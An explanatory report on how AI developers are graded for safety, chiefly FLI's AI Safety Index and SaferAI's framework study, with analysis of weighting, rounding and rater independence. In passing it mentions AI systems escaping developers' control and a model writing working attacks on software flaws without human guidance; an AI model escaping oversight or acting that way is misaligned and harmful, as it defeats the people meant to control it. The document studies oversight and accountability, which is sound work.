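# Safety scorecards for AI developers, and whether they can survive politics

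## What a safety scorecard is and how a rating can fail

A safety scorecard is a published rating of several organisations on the same indicators, usually summed up in a grade, a score or a number of stars. Each indicator is a practice or result that the rater judges. US hospitals have been rated this way for years. Since 2023, researchers and non-profits have also rated AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose AI models among the most capable to date. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, a panel of experts gives letter grades to nine developers.

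The scorecards discussed here deal mainly with severe risks: models that help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of their safety practice from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can safely learn the same way, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global. There is already evidence of the cyber risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026 and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance.

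A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The core of a good one is a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and twelve have published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

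California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, now requires the most advanced developers to publish their frameworks, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must also implement their frameworks, according to the bill's digest in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

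### The decisions behind a grade

A grade depends on at least six choices: who does the rating, which developers they rate, which indicators they use, what evidence they rely on, how they weight the indicators, and who the grade is for. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much developers disclose, the raters also work with the companies to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures, a step that outsiders rarely notice.

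The choice of rater determines who pays for the work, who may read a company's private documents, and how close the rater is to the companies it rates. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped G42 write its safety framework and later scored that framework, which ranked third of twelve. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so a suspicious reader can check the scoring, but not from the ranking alone.

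A scorecard's results also depend on which developers it rates. The same study covers the twelve developers that had published a framework, which is reasonable for a study of frameworks. But it leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that had promised one in Seoul and not delivered, so a developer could avoid a low score by publishing nothing. The Future of Life Institute does rate Mistral, and placed it last. Hospital ratings show a related problem, which is that they compare organisations that do different work. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) reports that 87% of US specialty hospitals received four or five stars in 2015, against 28% of all hospitals. The specialty hospitals also reported fewer of the measures used in the rating.

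Raters tend to choose indicators for which they already have data. Barclay and colleagues counted 15 measures of heart and circulatory care among the 57 behind the US hospital stars, which gives hospitals good reason to prioritize cardiology. With AI developers, the problem is missing data. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting trained models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

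Rated companies have the most influence over a scorecard through the evidence it uses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what each company had deliberately published. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting unreleased models from theft, where eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the search found no sufficient public document, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues defend the rule as fair because "companies themselves control their scores" by deciding what to publish. Companies do have that control, but it is also the rule's weakness, because a company's score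 can change with what it publishes even if its safety practices stay the same.

Investors want a scorecard to show exposure to risk, regulators want it to show unmet legal duties, and newspaper readers want one letter grade per company. The Future of Life Institute hopes to create reputational pressure on developers, and a letter grade is much more useful for that than a spreadsheet.

### Promises, practices and outcomes

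A scorecard can measure what a company promises, what it does, or what happens as a result. For biological weapons, the promise is a sentence in the developer's safety framework saying it will test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. The practice is the testing, including how hard the testers tried and whether their findings delayed a launch. The outcome is whether people with bad intentions get dangerous help from the model.

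Promises are the easiest of these to observe, because companies publish them on their websites. Four SaferAI researchers covered twelve companies by reading a little over 100 pages, though their analysis ran to 100,000 words. Practices are harder to observe because they mostly happen in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public documents rarely reveal the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

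Outcomes are even harder to measure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers rarely report how their most capable models perform on responsible-AI benchmarks, and there is no standardised data for tracking progress on qualities such as fairness and privacy. Severe harms are an added difficulty because they should be rare, so a year without a catastrophe does not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one that was lucky.

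A rater who grades developers on their promises has to hope that their practices match. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the rating can be too low for a developer with strong internal practices and thin documents, and too high for one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. Their example of the latter is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying test report despite a commitment to share such results. Companies also revise their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, version 3.3 in May and a version 3.4 after that, so a grade can easily describe a document that the company has already replaced.

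The choice of what to measure can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the companies' frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard with a wider set of indicators, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both may well be right, since they measure different things.

### How weights decide a ranking

A composite grade is a single grade that a rater makes by combining many indicators, either with weights or by judgement. Suppose a rater scores two invented developers, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 100 on three indicators. Alder has a well-written safety framework and a poor incident record, and Birch has the reverse.

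| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Weights, set 1 | Weights, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (promise) | 90 | 50 | 60% | 20% |
| Outside testing before release (practice) | 60 | 70 | 20% | 40% |
| Record of incidents (outcome) | 40 | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| **Composite: Alder** | | | **74** | **58** |
| **Composite: Birch** | | | **60** | **70** |

Each composite is a weighted sum. Under set 1, Alder gets $0.6 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 74$. Nothing about either company changes between the last two columns, and yet the leader does. If the weights are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, in the order of the table, Alder's lead over Birch is

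$$40w_1 - 10w_2 - 40w_3,$$

so Alder wins whenever the rater cares enough about documents. Equal weights don't offer a neutral way out, either: they put Birch ahead by 66.7 to 63.3, and they too express an opinion about what matters. The reversal does depend on the companies being good at different things. Had Alder beaten Birch on all three indicators, no set of weights could have put Birch first.

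Suppose Alder now declines to publish its incident record. If the rater takes an equally weighted average of the remaining scores, Alder rises from 63.3 to 75 and overtakes Birch. If the rater counts the missing record as zero, Alder falls to 50. Hospital ratings face the same problem. The US government's hospital star ratings average only the measures a hospital reports, and Barclay and colleagues note that hospitals reporting on more areas scored systematically worse, though it was unclear how much of the difference was real.

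In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (2022), the same three researchers, Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, later measured how much the official star ratings of 3,339 US hospitals depend on method. The official formula gives four areas of quality a weight of 0.22 each and a fifth area 0.12. Weighting all five equally changed the stars of 24.5% of hospitals, although the average hospital moved by only 2.6 percentile places. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations in which they also varied how to put the measures on a common scale and how to group them. On average, about half the hospitals changed stars, but most moved by a single star, and 79% of those with four or five stars kept four or five. A rating like this distinguishes good hospitals from poor ones tolerably well, but should not be trusted to distinguish hospitals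 with similar scores. AI scorecards are unlikely to do better, because they cover fewer organisations and use vaguer indicators.

A developer that dislikes its grade can nearly always find a defensible set of weights under which it does better, and can say so to a legislator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists political dispute over indicators and weights among the drawbacks of composite scores. It also describes "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. Their opponents reply that the overall score gets the attention of the press and, through the press, of policymakers.

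### Four ways to fail, and political durability

Even a well-built rating can fail once people start to care about it. *Gaming* means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. For example, a developer might add the missing headings to its safety framework but test its models exactly as before. *Capture* means that the rater comes to serve the rated, its funders or its political masters instead of the rating's users. An auditor might, for instance, round up a client's grade the month before the client renews the contract. People *ignore* a rating when those with power over the rated act as if it did not exist. Congress more or less did this with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office applied to federal programmes under President George W. Bush. A government can also *abolish* a rating, for example when a new minister closes the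 office that issues it.

Fixing one of these failures can cause another. Keeping the indicators secret makes them harder for companies to game, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the rater has been captured. If no law or contract depends on the grade, nobody has much reason to abolish it, but they also don't have much reason to read it.

A rating is politically durable if it is still published, under honest rules and with consequences, after the organizations it rates attack it or the government changes. A rating that outlasts three governments by giving everybody four stars has failed, though less visibly than one that a minister shuts down.

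### Who should grade, if anyone

One view is that outside experts should grade developers from public evidence. They don't need anyone's permission and can publish a failing grade without losing a client. The drawback, as the Future of Life Institute admits, is that it cannot verify what companies claim and must assume that official reports are truthful.

Brundage and colleagues prefer audits, in which an outside body with access to non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, examines a company's practices and claims. They want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence. That is difficult when the company being audited may be paying them, and the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

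Those who favour a public body would have the grading done by an institution that can demand documents by law and penalise bad results. Brundage and colleagues are wary of relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. But they also propose that a body with government-approved standards oversee the auditors, so the two camps disagree less than they first seem to.

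The remaining view is that nobody should publish grades, because a grade that looks certain but rests on unverified promises reassures people who should be worried. The non-aggregators take a milder position and would publish the evidence without an overall grade.

Much of the disagreement is about whether public documents show accurately enough what developers do. If the documents are accurate enough, raters don't need to spend money on inside access, but if they aren't, outside experts are only grading what developers write. The camps also disagree about whether a bad grade leads developers to change their practices or only their documents. Every rater depends on somebody, whether donors, clients or a legislature, so the camps argue about which dependence does the least damage. A private rater has no public budget for a hostile government to cut, but it can't compel developers to provide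 evidence. A public body can have that power, but only while the government allows it.

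## Grading by an expert panel: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a private non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, particularly AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. To grade AI developers, it relies on a panel of outside experts and mostly public evidence. Cumming (2025), in the FLI press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, writes that FLI was founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff, and is the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. FLI also campaigns for regulation. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, used the Summer 2025 grades to argue for legally binding safety standards, and in February 2026 the institute announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in the US. Poor grades help that campaign, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good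 reason to check how FLI arrives at them.

The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward AI developers for putting profits ahead of safety, and that a rater can counter this by "making companies' safety practices visible and comparable". Without a rater, anyone comparing two developers would have to search through technical reports, company policies, court filings and news stories. No developer wants to come last in a public comparison, and Tegmark hopes this will start a "race to the top" on safety.

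FLI wants policymakers and the public to be able to tell real safety measures from empty commitments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the latest grades as a reason for business customers to ask how well AI vendors govern themselves. The grades may also give employees something to cite when they argue for more safety work. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark thinks FLI's survey of the companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he is not a neutral source.

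The design has two other advantages. FLI doesn't need a company's cooperation, so it could grade the four companies that ignored its latest survey. Experts can also notice things that a checklist would miss. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stops people from criticising it.

### How FLI produces the grades

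The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index twice a year. The latest edition listed on its home page is Summer 2026, which came out in July.

For that edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chose nine companies to grade. It looked for developers of the most capable models, based on the Arena leaderboard rankings of 11 April 2026, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine included Mistral, the first European company in the Index. DeepSeek didn't have a model in the top ten at that point, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced AI.

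The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- *Risk assessment* (6 indicators) covers how companies test for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can run or review the tests.
- *Current harms* (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- *Safety frameworks* (4) uses indicators that FLI borrows from SaferAI, though FLI's own panel does the grading.
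- *Existential safety* (4) covers how a company plans to keep control of systems that match or exceed human abilities, and what research it does or supports towards that.
- *Governance and accountability* (4) is mostly about whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four indicators.
- *Information sharing* (10) ranges from whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models to how it lobbies on safety laws. One indicator is whether the company answered FLI's survey.

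FLI's staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own publications, but the staff also used benchmark results, outside research and journalism. To fill gaps, they emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Almost half the questions were about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

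The survey now also covers companies' financial and governance ties to the outside groups that test their models. This is useful because a company can call a test external even when the tester depends on its money. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both pay for some of their external testing. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and FLI now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before such use begins. Disclosing more gives reviewers more to criticise, but OpenAI still came first in risk assessment.

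The reviewers received all this evidence in grading sheets, along with summaries of the relevant Chinese, European and US state rules. The Chinese summary is there because Chinese companies rely more on government standards and less on voluntary public commitments, and a reviewer used to American practice might mistake that difference for neglect.

Seven reviewers did the grading. They include Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. Axios points out that several of them share FLI's serious concerns about advanced AI. That is hard to avoid when choosing experts who have spent years on these risks, but it makes it easy for a company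 with a bad grade to say the panel is biased.

Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew about. For each one they gave every company a letter, judged against a fixed standard and not against the other companies, so the whole industry could fail. FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain and left reviewers to decide what mattered most. It then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. If $n_d$ reviewers grade a company in domain $d$, and reviewer $r$ gives it a grade worth $g_{d,r}$ points, the overall score is

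$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{d,r}\right).$$

The points follow the usual US scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator has more influence in a domain with few indicators than in one with many. If the reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, an existential safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator.

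### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
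| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is 0.69 points, the largest between any two neighbours in the ranking. Only a large change in the method would close it, so the division between the top three developers and the rest looks reliable. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 points apart, so their order is not meaningful.

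Every company's lowest grade, or joint lowest, was in existential safety. The reviewers gave the three leading companies some credit for technical research and for supporting outside researchers, but found that none had an explicit strategy for keeping control of much more capable systems. No company's overall grade was in the B range, but Anthropic would have got a B-, with a score between 2.8 and 3.0, if this domain were left out. Readers who think such risks are remote will therefore find the grades too harsh, while those who think they are the main issue could reasonably find them too generous, since a company can lead the table with a D+ in this domain.

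### What rounding does to the letters

The overall scores don't match the letters in the table. Anthropic's six letters are worth

$$\frac{2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3}{6} = \frac{15.3}{6} = 2.55,$$

but its published score is 2.66. This isn't a mistake, because FLI averages the underlying domain scores and not the letters, and each letter covers a range of scores.

FLI appears to round down when it turns a score into a letter. All nine published scores are higher than the average of the company's letter grades, and no other common rounding rule can explain a score as high as Meta's. Meta's letters add up to 6.3 points, while its published score implies a total of about 7.9. Rounding each domain score to the nearest letter could lower Meta's total by at most 1.25 points across its six domains, but the gap is about 1.6 points.

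The overall grades follow the same pattern, which greatly changes how the results look. The last column here shows the letter closest to each company's Summer 2026 score.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Published letter, Summer 2026 | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
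| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

Moving the reviewers' grades by one step in a single domain would change six of the nine overall letter grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company ranked above a C+, and eWeek put the same finding in its headline. Both reported FLI's grades correctly, but a B- starts at 2.7, and Anthropic missed it by 0.04. If the reviewers in any one domain had each graded Anthropic one step higher, such as a B instead of a B-, it would have got a B- overall, and neither outlet could have reported that finding.

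A single reviewer might be enough to change Anthropic's overall grade. FLI keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid, which means outsiders can't see how much they disagree. Suppose four reviewers graded a domain and one gave Anthropic a B instead of a C. That would raise the domain score by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, enough to lift Anthropic to the next grade.

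Another of FLI's main findings depends even more on rounding. FLI reports that three companies failed, one each from the US, China and Europe, and concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. An F covers every score below 0.7, a much wider range than any other letter. Rounding to the nearest letter would give xAI and DeepSeek a D- and leave only Mistral with an F, 0.02 short of a D-. FLI's conclusion could still be right, since a D- is also a poor grade, but FLI could no longer support it by citing a failure in each region.

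Rounding down can be defended because FLI calls the values on its scale "grade boundaries", and a boundary can mean the minimum score for a grade. The scale is the same in the summaries of both 2025 editions, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). But FLI also uses these values to convert the reviewers' letters into points, so disagreement between reviewers tends to lower the published grade. If half the reviewers give a company a B- and half give it a C+, the average is 2.5 and the company gets a C+.

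Rounding to letter grades also makes small changes look like trends. OpenAI scored 2.31 in Winter 2025, just above the boundary for a C+, and 2.28 in Summer 2026, just below it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) marks the change from C+ to C with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but has no arrow because its grade stayed at C. FLI's full report also gives OpenAI two different grades, a C in the table and a C+ in the text just above it.

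OpenAI's overall score was also steadier than its grades in individual domains. Between the two editions, its grade rose in current harms and existential safety, fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and stayed the same in safety frameworks. Its risk assessment grade fell from a B to a C+, even though FLI says OpenAI now leads that domain. These changes are more useful than the arrow for understanding what happened at OpenAI.

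### Four editions

In the first Index, published in December 2024, seven experts graded six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, according to the United Nations University. The other five got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum.

The Index has grown since then. The Summer 2025 edition covered seven companies and 33 indicators, Winter 2025 covered eight and 35, and Summer 2026 covered nine and 37. Anthropic led each time with a C+, and its score hardly changed (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66).

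More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Three of the seven companies did so in Summer 2025 (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, making five of eight. In Summer 2026 Meta answered, having not done so in either of those editions, but xAI dropped out, leaving five of nine. Tegmark told Axios that there was little or no interest at first, and that the current level of participation "shows that they care". It does suggest that companies care about how they look in the Index, but filling in a questionnaire takes little effort and earns credit under one of the indicators.

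The Future of Life Institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so readers can follow each company over time. This works fairly well for Anthropic and much less well for companies near the bottom. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in Summer 2025, 1.02 that winter and 0.47 the following summer, and never answered the survey. Its safety practices are unlikely to have improved so much in five months and then fallen back almost as far in the next seven.

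Changes in the panel and the evidence may explain some of that movement. The panel had six members, then eight, then seven, and only four people served on all three. The benchmarks and other tests used to grade current harms also changed, and the latest edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use. With so few reviewers, replacing one or two could easily change a score, particularly when evidence is scarce and reviewers must decide how harshly to treat the gaps.

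xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is ambiguous for a similar reason. It had answered the previous two surveys and did not answer this one, and its letters for governance and information sharing both dropped. The company may have become less careful, or it may just have told the reviewers less. Its failing grade in current harms rests on firmer ground, because reviewers could point to reports that people used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children.

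### What FLI admits it cannot do

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still cannot verify what companies claim, which is its most serious limitation. FLI says it also often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no whistleblowing policy, but nobody has reported that they punished a whistleblower. Some reviewers thought there was not much to evaluate. All three companies got an F for governance, which may be a fair penalty for secrecy but is little evidence of how they treat an employee who raises a concern.

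FLI concludes that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how their companies behave, and that stated commitments are therefore "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet company documents make up most of the evidence for the Index's grades. Reviewers can correct for a misleading document only when a journalist, a lawsuit or a former employee has exposed it, as happened with Meta's whistleblowing policy. A company with equally bad practices that nobody had exposed would have kept the better grade.

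Much of the current harms domain consists of benchmark scores, which are easy to compare but leave out many of the harms people report, such as chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. FLI thinks the domain therefore probably understates the damage, and advises readers to treat benchmark results as a minimum. FLI also admits that its focus on things it can document may undervalue safety culture, meaning how seriously people inside a company take safety from day to day.

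FLI also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework, for example, rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers praised the framework as the most detailed in the industry, and its improvements may have outweighed the retreat. But without fixed weights or published individual grades, nobody outside the panel can tell how much the retreat lowered the grade, if at all.

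## Scoring against written criteria

Some raters write down detailed criteria, score every company on each one, and publish the evidence behind each score, unlike the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These raters still rely on judgement, but they show where they used it, so a company can dispute a specific score and anyone else can read the same evidence and decide who is right.

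### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI has taken this approach furthest. In its study of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues compared each framework with the way industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking manage risk. Their 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- *Risk identification* covers how a company lists known risks, looks for new ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
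- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it is getting close to that limit.
- *Risk treatment* covers safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, and how the company checks that they work.
- *Risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what outsiders get to see.

Twelve companies and 65 criteria make 780 scores. The researchers published each one with quotations from the framework, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement.

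Every criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept. To satisfy it, the framework must clearly set a limit for each type of risk, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or else describe an unacceptable scenario. Scores can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and the study defines each one. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% if it deals with part of it in little detail, and 75% if it covers it well with minor gaps. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than vague language such as "we may consider".

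The criterion on having an executive in charge of risk is an example. Anthropic got 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% because they each mention a related role but don't describe it properly. The median was 0% because most of the frameworks have nothing on the subject. A company at 0% can see what it would have to write to catch up with Anthropic, which is much more useful than getting a D for governance.

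The researchers then took a weighted average of the scores in each dimension:

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
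| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **17%** | **16%** | **18%** |

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it is 14 points ahead. OpenAI is ahead on two of the other three dimensions. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions were weighted equally. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came second on governance. That could mean that SaferAI gives good advice, or that knowing what the scorers look for helps a company score well.

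Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which it has since replaced. Because the criteria are written down, a rater can score the new version on the same 65 points and show where it got better or worse. SaferAI says it will keep its method fixed to allow such comparisons, although it did change the method after its first ratings in 2024, which drew on all of a company's public documents. The new study covers only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a research paper may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unexpected dangers, but a reader can't tell from that whether the company still does this testing.

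### The peer ceiling

The researchers chose an ambitious benchmark on purpose, and they say low scores may be natural in a field this young. A company that scored 18% might call the standard unrealistic, so the researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best provision any of the twelve companies has adopted on each criterion.

If company $i$ scores $s_{ij}$ on criterion $j$, and that criterion has a share $w_j$ of the total weight, the company's overall score and the peer ceiling are

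$$S_i = \sum_j w_j s_{ij}, \qquad C = \sum_j w_j \max_i s_{ij}.$$

Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80% and 20%, and the other scores 20% and 80%. Both average 50%, but a framework that combined the stronger half of each company's framework would score 80%.

For the real companies, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. This answers the complaint that the standard is impossible well, since at least one company has already put each borrowed provision in writing. The gap between ceiling and median is largest in governance, at 75% to 20%. Companies can copy risk officers and internal audits from other industries, but seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, so copying would help less, and nobody has yet published a good way to do much of that work.

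The 54% ceiling is probably a little too high, though. It takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, so if the researchers scored one company too generously, the error was more likely to raise the ceiling than the median. The ceiling also depends on which companies are in the study. Without Anthropic, the best score for having a risk officer would fall from 75% to 25%. And provisions that each work in one company might not work together in another. The researchers say only that closing the gap could make a substantial difference to safety, if better frameworks do reduce risk.

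### Where the judgement goes

With written criteria, much of the judgement happens earlier, when somebody chooses the criteria. SaferAI's criteria come from a 2025 paper on risk management whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the study's six authors. Many of the criteria also match practices that experts broadly supported in an earlier survey. But a company that disagrees with SaferAI about what good risk management is will get a low score however carefully the researchers read its framework.

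Cohere says its framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that copy themselves, because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether companies explain why they exclude a risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it, so Cohere got 10% at most, a score for frameworks that barely acknowledge the subject. That seems harsh, since Cohere did give a reason, even if it's a weak one. Readers can dispute the score only because SaferAI published the quotation.

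Judgement also affects how much credit a company gets for detail. Only Google DeepMind covers all four risk areas SaferAI suggests, but it scored 43% on classifying known risks, against 63% for OpenAI. The researchers credit OpenAI with dividing the risk of losing control of AI into several types and tracking each separately. Another rater might reasonably have given breadth more weight than detail.

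A more serious problem is that the criteria check whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for setting a clear limit on dangerous abilities, even if the limit is so high that its tests never catch anything in time. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire an auditor who doesn't know the subject. Stelling and colleagues admit that their method can't detect either problem, and that public ratings may encourage promises made mainly for reputation.

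Still, a close reading reveals things that a quick look would miss. Several companies define their risks relative to what competitors are doing, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Some companies have also weakened their commitments without explaining why. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities. The company then released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits in tests of its cyber abilities. The final framework, released in August 2025, dropped the limits. The researchers conclude that today's frameworks are more useful to companies working out their own approach than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

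### Scoring promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues had a different problem, because the promises they were scoring hadn't been written to be scored. The White House's document set out eight commitments in three pages, and some are extremely vague. One commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. The researchers took the wording of their 30 indicators from the document, then wrote specific tests for each. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection did.

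OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments. Its members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Members may well be more careful, but they also have the most experience writing this sort of document, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

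Every indicator counts equally, but public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders who find security flaws have only two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. These weights result from how the researchers divided the White House's sentences into indicators, and probably no one would have chosen them deliberately.

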